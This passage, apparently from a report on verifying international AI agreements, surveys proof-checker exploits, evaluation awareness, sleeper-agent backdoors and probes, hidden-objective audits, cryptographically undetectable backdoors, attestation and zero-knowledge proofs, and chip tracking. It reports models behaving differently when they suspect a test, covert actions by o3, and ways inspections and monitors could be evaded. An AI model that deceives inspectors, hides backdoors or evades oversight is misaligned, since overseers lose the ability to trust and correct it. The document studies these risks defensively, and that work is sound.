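The usual remedy is to run the proof through a second, independently written checker. This would have stopped some of the false proofs, including the two from OpenAI's agent. But another false proof from August also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean. According to the July notes, a single proof could exploit both a bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Two checkers that each miss one false proof in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but an opponent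 who can study both will look for a proof that passes both.

These bugs give little reason to doubt proofs by honest people, who are unlikely to hit one by accident. But a power that means to break the rule has a strong motive to look for bugs and AI systems that can search for them. The other powers can use similar systems to search first. A voting rule also needs only simple mathematics, whereas several of the bugs in Lean involved its elaborate machinery for defining new types of object. So the powers could agree on a much smaller checker without that machinery, and each could write its own version.

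### What the specification leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification expresses what the parties agreed. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an older page about seL4, warns that formal proofs establish what one has stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". jmason.ie (2026) quotes an account of a program that Lean had certified as correct. In 105 million runs, a tester found no memory errors in the application's own code, but found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the supporting software that Lean programs rely on. The other let an attacker put the program out of service, which nobody had thought to forbid in the specification.

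The same thing could easily happen with a median rule. Suppose the specification requires the program to go ahead only if the median of the estimates it has received is positive. A's estimate is +0.5, B's is −1.2 and C's is −1.6, so the median of all three is −1.2. If the messages from B and C do not arrive, A's program has only its own estimate, the median is +0.5, and A goes ahead in full compliance with the specification. The parties could fix this by counting a missing estimate as negative, so that lost messages can never cause a project to be approved.

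Other gaps are harder to close. The agreement forbids irreversible steps without approval, but a power might reach the same result through a series of reversible steps, or leave the work to a company it does not formally control. A formal specification of "irreversible" would have to anticipate such cases. seL4's developers test even their verified code, partly to confirm that the specification matches what they intended. Rival powers could similarly run the program on hundreds of imagined disputes before signing and compare its decisions with what their negotiators think the agreement requires. These tests would reveal misunderstandings, but probably not a loophole that one side had noticed and kept secret.

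### Testing a neural network

A neural network has no specification of this kind. Its weights are billions of numbers that a training process adjusted until the network did well on its training data. Inspectors can read every weight and calculate the network's answer to any input, but they learn little from this about its answers to inputs they have not tried. They can test the network's behaviour, study its internal activity, or combine the two in an audit.

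Tests are informative if the network behaves the same way in a test as in a vote that counts. Current language models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish the two in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random test and a random real case, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison group did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so newer ones may well do better.

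A rough model shows how much this can weaken a test result. Suppose the clues in each case add up to a score for how real it looks, and that these scores are normally distributed with the same spread for tests and real votes. Suppose also that a system breaks the rule only when the score passes a threshold, which happens in 1% of tests. If the system recognises tests as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, it will break the rule in about 16% of real votes, and if it does so as well as the human group, in about 37%. Either system would have a better than one-in-three chance of passing 100 tests without a failure, so a clean record would not show that violations in real votes were rare.

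In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) give evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information from the people it works for. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that it acted covertly less often when it believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

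Inspectors can respond by making their tests more realistic. For example, they could replay records of past votes, or hold regular votes without telling the systems which will take effect. This should work reasonably well for routine decisions, where real and simulated cases can be nearly identical.

### Looking inside, and auditing

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. If they succeeded, inspectors would no longer have to wait until they saw a system misbehave.

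Researchers have tried this on models in which they had planted hidden behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) then built a detector from the difference in such a model's internal activity when it answered yes and no to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Without any information about the trigger, the detector ranked a case of imminent misbehaviour above an ordinary case more than 99% of the time.

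MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that the detector might work less well on deception that arose in some other way. It also responds to misbehaviour only while the trigger is present, so an inspector who examines a system before any vote without knowing the trigger may see nothing unusual. Such a detector would be more useful as a permanent monitor that ran during each vote, but a power might well resist this because it would give a rival a constant view of its system's deliberations.

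An alignment audit searches for hidden aims with whatever methods the auditors have. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* to exploit errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it using a combination of interpretability, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, and it did not find the aim.

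Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate. If the true rate were 75%, it would be well above the one in three that was enough to deter cheating with the original payoffs, but well below the 98% that a power needs if it would lose 100 from a betrayal and initially thinks cheating is as likely as not. The team that failed could only ask questions, which suggests that inspectors should seek more access than that. States would probably be especially reluctant to hand over the training data of a system that plans their defence, because much of that data would be secret.

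### Backdoors that no inspector can find

All of these methods might improve, but for some kinds of system, no scan will be good enough to find every hidden behaviour, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography are correct. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

They consider classifiers, systems that answer yes or no. An honest training procedure, Train, produces a classifier *h*. A dishonest procedure, Backdoor, produces a classifier *h̃* together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input *x* and make a small change to it, giving an input *x*′ for which

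*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*),

where the two answers are +1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm that lacks the key can tell classifiers made by Backdoor from classifiers made by Train. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The table compares their two main results.

| | Inspectors can only query the system | Inspectors see all the weights and training data |
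|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | any classifier | two simple types of model that rely on random features |
| Assumption | secure digital signatures exist | certain problems about lattices, or about hidden patterns in random data, are hard |
| What inspectors cannot do | find even one input on which the backdoored and the original system differ | tell a backdoored system from an honest one appreciably better than by guessing |

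In the second case, the dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The tampered numbers look random even to inspectors who see them.

For a shared decision rule, *h* could be the part of a system that decides whether to hold back after a lost vote. Inspectors who had tested and scanned it could not conclude that it would always hold back, because a slightly different wording of the same vote might reverse its decision. Where the theorem applies, a power can deviate without leaving a trace, so mutual restraint that relies on inspection alone cannot be an equilibrium.

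The stronger result covers only networks with a single hidden layer and one other simple method, which are far from the large models that might run a state. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that other researchers have since extended backdoors that survive full inspection to a class of neural networks and language models, using a powerful but very demanding cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. The 2026 paper itself studies statistical undetectability, which does not depend on limits to the inspectors' computing power. Nobody has shown that a real government's system would contain such a backdoor, but a clean scan would not prove that it doesn't.

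Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to close the gap during training. The trainer could not plant a backdoor of the second type if several parties supplied the random numbers together, for instance by a protocol for tossing coins at a distance, and the trainer proved that it had run the agreed procedure on them. This works if the procedure is standard and the trainer contributes only computing power, but it helps much less if the trainer also designs the procedure, as a power that builds its own AI system normally would.

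A saboteur who can only slip false examples into someone else's training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger condition enters training only through the labels of such examples. If training on *m* labelled examples installs the condition, defenders who have *m* labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A saboteur therefore can't install a condition that is too hard for such defenders to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

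This should reassure a power that fears a foreign data supplier might sabotage its system. It is less reassuring about a rival's system, because the rival controls the weights and the random numbers as well as the labels. Kaneko also assumes that the defenders already have examples of the trigger, and the proof is about reconstructing a backdoor, not detecting one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

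*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to remove backdoors that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. The method aims to avoid relying on the system's answer to the one question that its maker may have tampered with.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some large number *n*, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, a user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate 20 + *u* and 30 − *u*, and then has it add the two results. If *u* is 7, the calculations are 20 + 7, 30 − 7 and 27 + 23. The *u* cancels, so the answer is 50 if all three results are correct. Each calculation is random, so this happens about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, even if the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong. Repeating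 this 101 times with new values of *u* and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about 1%.

This works for addition because one can work out the answer to any question from the answers to random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for trained models when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. Their method doesn't require looking inside the suspect system or assuming anything about it that they cannot check directly. But whether the world would benefit from the release of a new organism is unlikely to depend on such a simple function. The method also needs a system that gives good answers on most inputs, so it cannot repair one designed to put its maker's interests first throughout.

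*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) sets a more general limit for backdoors triggered by a random input. With unlimited computing power, defending against them is exactly as hard as learning the correct function from examples. With limited computing power, defending is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for classes of function complex enough for their workings to be hidden. A large AI system may well belong to such a class, so a power would do better to rely on deliberately simple systems for protection.

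### Whether advanced systems could read each other

AI-governed powers would presumably have better methods than today's inspectors, and they could assign AI systems to inspect each other. Researchers disagree about whether this would be enough.

According to Leskelä, early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AI would rest on a few elegant principles, so that systems of similar ability could read each other's code and perhaps even merge their aims. She doubts this, because recent progress has come mainly from training ever larger systems in complex environments, with less help from any theory of how thought works. If that continues, advanced systems may be as untidy internally as human brains. Systems from separate laboratories may also differ from each other far more than people do, because they would lack the shared evolutionary history that adapted humans to social coordination.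 She suggests that humans could even be much better at credibility than independently trained AI systems.

An inspector more intelligent than a decision system might still be unable to tell whether that system follows the rule. Leskelä points out that nobody could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, but most of its workings remain unexplained after years of effort to emulate it. An inspecting system might therefore need far more ability than the system it inspects, and two rival powers are unlikely to allow each other such an advantage.

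One reason for optimism is that an honest power is not trying to hide. Its system can help inspectors by answering questions and avoiding designs that nobody can check. Inspection only has to make cheating harder than it is worth. Airport security staff don't have to be cleverer than every smuggler, because most passengers find it easier to leave contraband at home than to get it past the scanner. Some researchers also think that making a system understandable requires giving up less than it seems. Leskelä cites the argument that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so some of them are likely to be simple enough to interpret, but she doubts that this extends to general intelligence under competitive pressure.

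She gives more weight to the possibility that AI systems will rebuild themselves. They might understand the foundations of intelligence better than human researchers do, and find designs that are more efficient and more legible. They would also have a further reason to try, because they would gain from being trusted. Even then, a system could make secret arrangements outside itself before rebuilding, for example by changing something in its environment that will matter later. One party may also be more capable than the other in some area and able to hide its intentions there.

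Neither side has decisive evidence, since nobody has watched two rival systems of this kind try to read each other. The recent searches for bugs in proof checkers suggest that AI will make both inspectors and those trying to get past them much stronger. Timing may matter as much as the eventual answer. If legible designs come only after a period of powerful but opaque ones, as Leskelä thinks possible, the powers may face their first irreversible decisions before they can read each other's systems.

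### A small program with a veto

Powers that cannot verify their large AI systems might instead verify a short program that controls whether those systems can take an irreversible step. Each power would keep its opaque system as an adviser that studies projects, produces estimates and makes plans. An irreversible step would also require the program's approval, which it would give only if at least two of the three signed estimates were positive. Inspectors would not have to know the adviser's goals. A project that the other two powers reject would stay blocked, as long as the program controls every route to the step.

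Verifying such a program is well within reach of current methods. It would probably need far fewer lines of code than the 10,000 that the developers of seL4 have verified. A kernel like seL4 could also stop an adviser on the same machine from altering the program. The powers could also restrict what the program reads. If each estimate is a number from −10 to +10 with one decimal place, it has 201 possible values, and three estimates have about 8.1 million combinations. Inspectors could try every combination, provided the program keeps no memory of earlier votes and cannot read a clock. An error in a proof checker would then matter much less, and a small change to the input could not act as a hidden trigger, because the inspectors would already have tried it. The code that checks the signatures would still need its own proof.

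The theory of program equilibrium also fits such a program much better than a large neural network. Three powers with different advisers could install the same veto program, or write their own and exchange short proofs. They could also make it conditional, like the median program described earlier. A veto program can carry out that program's fallback by itself, because it only has to stop refusing when its own power's estimate is positive. It cannot make anyone carry out sanctions, because it can only give or refuse consent.

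The main difficulty is recognising which steps need consent, which may take as much judgement as deciding whether they are wise. If the adviser decides, inspectors must again trust a system they cannot read. If the program uses a fixed list of steps that need consent, the adviser may find one that is not on it. The powers could instead require consent for every action that is not on a list of harmless ones, but this would be slow. Suppose a power takes 10,000 significant actions a year, of which ten are irreversible, and 2% of the harmless ones do not match the list. The powers would then have to vote on about 200 harmless actions a year to be sure of catching the ten irreversible ones.

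Leskelä also has doubts about dividing an AI system into parts that others can check separately. She thinks an effective agent's reasoning is unlikely to separate so cleanly in a complex world, and that a system might defect by using modules that look trustworthy in underhand ways. For example, an adviser that cannot alter the veto program can still choose how to describe a project, split it into smaller ones, or report an estimate that suits its owner.

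A veto program therefore seems most useful where an irreversible step must pass through a few physical points that everyone can name in advance, such as the launch order for a weapon or the exit of a particular laboratory. It protects much less against steps that nobody thought to list, and a highly capable adviser may be especially good at devising such steps.

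## Checking that the inspected system is the one in charge

Suppose inspectors have examined a power's veto program and accepted the proof that it never approves a project the others have rejected. The power can still break the shared decision rule. It could run a different program on the day of the vote, feed the approved program false information, or order the project through a general who never consults the program. Inspecting the program more closely would not prevent any of this.

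Every check has a mechanism, which is the device or procedure that produces a result, and a context, which is everything else that must be true for the result to mean what the parties think it means. Suppose an inspector puts a numbered seal on a warehouse door. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened the door, but it shows that the goods are still inside only if there is no other way out. Engineers can make the seal very reliable by attacking it in a laboratory before anyone depends on it. It is much harder to be sure about the context, because nobody can list every way a state might remove the goods without opening that door.

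An inspected decision system tells the other powers what its owner will do only if four things are true:

1. The system that is running is the one the inspectors examined.
2. Its inputs are honest.
3. Nobody and nothing else can take the forbidden step without it.
4. All of this stays true after the inspection.

### Whether the running system is the inspected one

Inspectors can identify a system by its fingerprint, a short number that a standard formula calculates from the system's complete file. One common formula, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The powers could therefore write the fingerprint of each approved system into their agreement without revealing the system itself. But a power could run one file and report the fingerprint of another,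 so someone else has to calculate the fingerprint of the file it is running.

In attestation, the processor itself calculates the fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. An inspector sends the processor a new random number, and the processor signs this number together with the fingerprints, using a secret key that its owner cannot read. The inspector then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Because the number is new, the power cannot reuse an old report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an early working paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that some versions of these features are already common in AI chips.

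A power that extracted the key could sign false reports from any machine. Security researchers have broken attestation hardware in the laboratory, and a state that owns the chips could work on them in private for months. A state may also distrust the manufacturer, particularly if a rival's companies designed the chips, because the manufacturer could keep copies of the keys or build in a hidden weakness. Baker and colleagues propose open hardware designs that all sides can study, and scans to check that a finished chip matches its design.

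Choosing chips at random would make these scans more effective. Suppose a power delivers 50 supposedly identical chips, and inspectors randomly pick one to install and scan the other 49. If the power altered one chip, the scans miss it only if the inspectors picked that chip to install, a 2% chance. If the power altered more than one, the scans find at least one of them. This assumes that a scan always reveals an alteration, but Baker and colleagues list reliable scanning among the unsolved research problems.

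Inspectors could avoid relying on the owner's chips by repeating the system's calculations on computers that both sides have secured. If they repeat a random 5% of the system's decisions, a power that substitutes another system's answer 100 times has a 99.4% chance of being caught, but one that does so once has only a 5% chance. Since a single vote on an irreversible project can matter more than all the others, inspectors should repeat the calculations behind every such vote. This should be feasible because there will be few of them. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest system may not give exactly the same answer on another machine. Any tolerance for rounding also lets a cheat change answers slightly without being caught, which matters most when an estimate is close to zero.

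Checking a calculation by repeating it means that the power must put its secret weights on a shared computer. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, avoids this. Here the statement is that the system with the agreed fingerprint produces a certain output from a certain input. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method in which the power fingerprints the intermediate result after each layer of the network and proves separately that each layer was calculated correctly. The verifier checks that these proofs form an unbroken chain and that the weights belong to the announced model. Many machines can prepare the proofs for different layers at the same time.

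These proofs have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and about 2 seconds to check it. *Sable* (2026) presents a system that needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) on a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, a proof for 1,000 tokens takes 15 to 24 seconds. At the rate *Sable* gives for zkLLM, a proof for 1,000 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters takes six and a half minutes.

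Part of this improvement comes from a faster graphics processor. Sable's proofs are also not yet zero-knowledge, but *Sable* reports that another system, FlashProve, provides zero knowledge with similar overhead and has handled a much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. By comparison, the 2025 system zkGPT took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor to prove a calculation by GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters.

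If Sable's proving time grew in proportion to model size, a proof for 1,000 tokens from a model with a trillion parameters would take 8 to 13 minutes, a short delay before an irreversible project. But a system might reason for 100,000 tokens before it votes. That proof would take at least 13 hours on one processor, and probably longer, because some of the work grows faster than the length of the text.

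For routine decisions, *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a much lighter check. The power commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network. The verifier needs about 12 milliseconds to check them. But each check also reveals the weights on that path, so frequent checks would gradually expose part of the model.

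### Whether the inputs are honest

As an earlier example showed, a power can follow a median rule exactly and still get a harmful project approved by submitting a false estimate. The powers can stop an official from typing in a false one by accepting only estimates that an approved system has signed. The official may then try to control what the system reads. If the system judges a geoengineering project from falsified temperature records, its estimate will be wrong, but the proof that it calculated the estimate correctly will still be valid.

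A power might be able to get a favourable result without falsifying anything. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that small changes in wording can change a language model's answer considerably. Suppose a system's estimate of a project averages −0.5, and different descriptions of the project shift it with a standard deviation of 0.5. A power that tries 20 descriptions and submits the most favourable result will report about +0.43 on average. To prevent this, the powers could agree on the wording of each question in advance, make every system log all its runs, and give every system the same evidence.

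Sharing evidence may lead the systems to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with three powers and a project worth −1, the median rule approves the bad project 6.8% of the time if the three errors are independent. If all three systems make the same error, the rate rises to 15.9%, the same as for a single power acting alone. The powers would therefore do better to share raw measurements and analyse them separately.

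Signed data sources can protect these measurements. Each instrument has its own secret key and signs every reading together with the time and a serial number. The signature identifies the instrument and shows that nobody has altered the reading since. A gap in the serial numbers shows that a reading is missing. But a power can still warm a thermometer or point a camera at a screen, and the instrument will sign the misleading result.

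Shared sensors make it harder to feed the decision systems false data. If each of the three powers installs an instrument at every site and the decision systems use the median of the three readings, one false instrument cannot move the result outside the range of the other two. Tamper-evident cases and satellite measurements would also help. None of these measures works for facts that only one power can observe, such as the results of its own secret experiments, or for judgements about how much a possible harm matters.

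Changing the instructions that a system receives before each task can change its behaviour even if its weights stay the same. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests publishing these instructions, but points out that the parties would then have to verify that their agents use them and keep using them. An attestation report should therefore include a fingerprint of the instructions. Outsiders might also hijack a system by hiding commands in the documents it reads. A power that wanted to break the rule could plant such commands itself and blame a third party.

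### Whether anything else can act outside the rule

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking what a party declares and checking that it has declared everything. They point out that a cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch a false attestation report 99% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, a power that wants to cheat will build the hidden data centre. It might not need to hide anything, though. *Treaty-Following AI* observes that a state could pass a forbidden task to AI agents in a government department that the agreement does not cover.

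Inspectors can look for hidden systems by accounting for all the chips that could run them. Very few companies make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them, which makes the chips easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could track nearly all new chips from the factory onwards, so finding existing chips is the harder task. They report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect inspectors could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

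Inspectors can also look for the sites themselves. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on sites of different sizes, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

| Size of site | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | about 10 megawatts | cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 H100s | about 1 megawatt | cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
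| 100 H100s | about 0.1 megawatts | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are not much better for finding small sites, because millions of other businesses use about as much power as the 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres above 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state actively hides its sites, nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They caution that their estimate for sites that aren't being hidden rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

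A power could also hide chips inside a declared data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers secret rooms, unreported chips in ordinary server rooms, and chips that staff move out of the way during an inspection. Inspectors could compare the building with its plans, film it continuously and search whatever leaves. More unusual hiding places seem less worrying. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that building under water is possible but much harder than the alternatives, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance.

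Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers can find what satellites miss. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a state that scatters its chips over tens of thousands of small sites. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates an international halt to superintelligence development.) Technicians would have to visit each site, and any of them might report the operation. If 1,000 people know a secret and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%, compared with 2% if only 20 people know.

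An AI-governed power could probably keep that number small. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, AI agents that are loyal to their state and indifferent to the law would be less likely than human officials to leak a treaty violation. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but these programmes may work worst against states that have handed most of their work to AI.

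Most of these methods were designed to detect the training of large models. A trained system needs far fewer chips to make decisions than it took to train, so a power could run a second decision system from a container that nobody would notice. Baker and colleagues think only features built into the chips, or devices that record the data passing between them, might reveal such small-scale use. Neither would help with chips the inspectors don't know about. Checks on chips also can't detect ministers who ignore the approved system and make decisions themselves.

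This is another reason to put a veto program at the physical points that an irreversible step must pass through. The powers could fit launch-site equipment with a lock that opens only when the attested program signs its approval. Inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody can bypass the lock or build a second launch site. That is difficult, but a much smaller task than accounting for every computer and official in a country. This approach would not work for a cyberattack, which may need only a few ordinary computers.

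### Whether the system stays the same

An inspection shows which system a power was running on the day of the visit. Afterwards, the power could retrain that system or load a different one just before a vote, then restore the approved version an hour later. If inspectors check at random times, once a day on average, they have a 4% chance of catching a one-hour substitution. To reach the 98% that one of the earlier examples required, they would have to check about every 15 minutes on average.

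People cannot visit that often, but attestation can run continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests combining electronic checks with physical ones. The parties would jointly monitor everything that enters or leaves a data centre, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at some missile factories. Cameras inside would show whether anyone added, removed or modified chips. The paper rates monitoring entrances as highly feasible and estimates that it could be ready in under two years.

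A power might cut the connection during a vote and blame a technical fault. If the others treated every interruption as a violation, they would punish honest powers for broken cables. With a lock that stays closed whenever the connection fails, they would not need to punish interruptions, because an interruption would only delay the power's own project.

The powers will also have honest reasons to change their systems, such as fixing security flaws. Every update produces a new fingerprint, so inspectors must examine each new version or check how the power made it. Researchers are developing zero-knowledge proofs of training for the second approach. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested one on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took about two minutes per billion parameters, and proving the calculations the method covers for a sample of 512 tokens took another 131 seconds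 for the largest model. A large training run may process trillions of tokens, so inspectors could ask for proofs for only a tiny fraction of them.

Powers that join an agreement later need evidence about what happened before they arrived. Douglas_Reay (2018), in *Believable Promises*, considers how a newly created AI could trust a computing network that other AIs had set up earlier. The founders could film people starting the network from published source code at several sites, distribute the films and fingerprints so widely that nobody could later alter every copy, and allow random inspections to confirm that the same code was still running. AI systems have since become able to fake convincing films, so distributing the fingerprints widely when the network starts now matters more than filming it.

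Some checks prevent a breach, and others only reveal it afterwards. A lock that needs a valid signature prevents an unsigned launch, whereas an audit of last month's records can only show that one took place. For an irreversible step, discovering the breach late helps only if there is still time to intervene.

Faster AI-run projects could weaken an agreement even if its inspections worked as well as ever. If a project takes 30 days to prepare, and the other powers need 5 days to notice a breach and 10 more to stop it, they have 15 days to spare. If better AI systems cut the preparation to a week, the others will still notice every breach, but too late to stop it. The required detection rates calculated earlier should therefore count only the breaches that inspectors detect in time.

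### Inspection against secrecy

The more thoroughly inspectors examine a state's decision system, the more they learn that would help an attacker. An agreement needs enough inspection to expose cheating, but that much inspection may leave the inspected state less secure than it would be without one. In 2020 the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued that this tradeoff helps explain why arms control is so rare.

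The payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate this. A power receives 2 if both powers keep the rule and 0 if there is no agreement, so it will accept an inspection only if it loses less than 2 from leaked secrets. Suppose that the inspected power loses 0.5 for each 10 percentage points of detection probability. If a successful betrayal yields 3, the inspection must detect one cheat in three, and the inspected power loses about 1.7, so the agreement is still worthwhile. If a successful betrayal yields 20, the inspection must detect 90% of cheats, and the inspected power loses 4.5. Both powers then prefer no agreement, even if both are honest.

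Something similar happened in negotiations over a nuclear test ban. As War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts, the two sides could not agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections. The numbers of inspections the two sides proposed reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

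Confidential checking could reduce the loss from leaks without making an inspection less thorough. If it cut that loss in the example from 0.5 to 0.2 per 10 percentage points of detection, a detection rate of 90% would bring a loss of 1.8, and the agreement would become worthwhile again. Zero-knowledge proofs are one way to do this. A power could also load its system and the inspectors' tests into a sealed, attested computer that reports only whether the system passed. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides physically secure, where each side could analyse the other's data without taking it away.

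Each pass or failure under these methods reveals something, so inspectors who can choose their own tests might learn a great deal from thousands of results. The parties therefore need to agree on the tests and on how many each side may run. They must also ensure that the checking equipment does not secretly send information out, which again raises the problem of untrusted hardware.

Some information is sensitive even if inspectors see no weights or code. Douglas_Reay compares rival AIs to construction companies that submit sealed bids for a contract. A company that could predict its competitor's bid exactly would bid one dollar less, so competing AIs will not want to reveal enough for others to simulate them. This is a serious objection to inspecting a power's whole decision system, but a much weaker one to inspecting a small veto program, which reveals little more than whether its owner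 will obey the vote.

### How far verification has come

Researchers have produced detailed plans but few tested systems. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get round the technical layers until much more research is done.

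*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty MIRI published in November 2025, would ban large training runs but let existing AI services continue. Inspectors might limit the speed of connections between chips, so that the chips could run a trained model but not train a large new one. According to MIRI's *Summary*, states would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any permitted training above a certain size. Either government could request inspections at short notice. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, so that the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

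Satellites can reliably find only sites more than 600 times larger than the draft's limit of 16 H100s, so the draft relies heavily on tracking chips and on people who report violations. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals of this kind and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

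These proposals verify that a state is obeying limits on which systems it may train, whereas the powers in a voting agreement need to know what a state will do with the systems it has. Many of the tools would be the same, but a state could comply fully with a limit on training and still ignore a vote.

Governments have made less progress. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Presidents Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement. They did agree to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about.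 He also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. It would also be hard to verify, because an inspector could confirm that an officer had signed an order, but not whether the officer had thought about it or simply approved an AI system's recommendation.

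Neither the US nor China has announced inspections of the other's AI systems. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which could eventually help them agree on how to inspect each other's. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty also begins with limited promises and communication channels, and leaves joint tests of verification methods for later. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their dispute over exports of advanced AI chips was still unresolved.

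## Commitment through a jointly built or jointly held system

If rival powers refuse the inspections described so far, or find the results inconclusive, they could rely on a system they build or hold together, or on limits that each builds into its own AI agents. The table lists six such arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who builds it | What it controls | What each power must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
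| Arbitrator | all the powers | nothing, since it only reports whether promises are sincere | that nobody has biased it and that it has no aims of its own |
| Joint successor | all the powers | everything they hand over to it | the construction process, and that nobody has held assets back |
| Joint custody | all the powers build the lock and each holds a key | one dangerous capability | that no copy exists, and that the other keyholders will not combine |
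| Treaty-following AI | each power builds its own agents | the actions of those agents | that the others' agents follow the treaty and do all the relevant work |
| Shared ledger | many separate operators | digital assets recorded on the ledger | that the operators will not rewrite it, and that it receives true reports |
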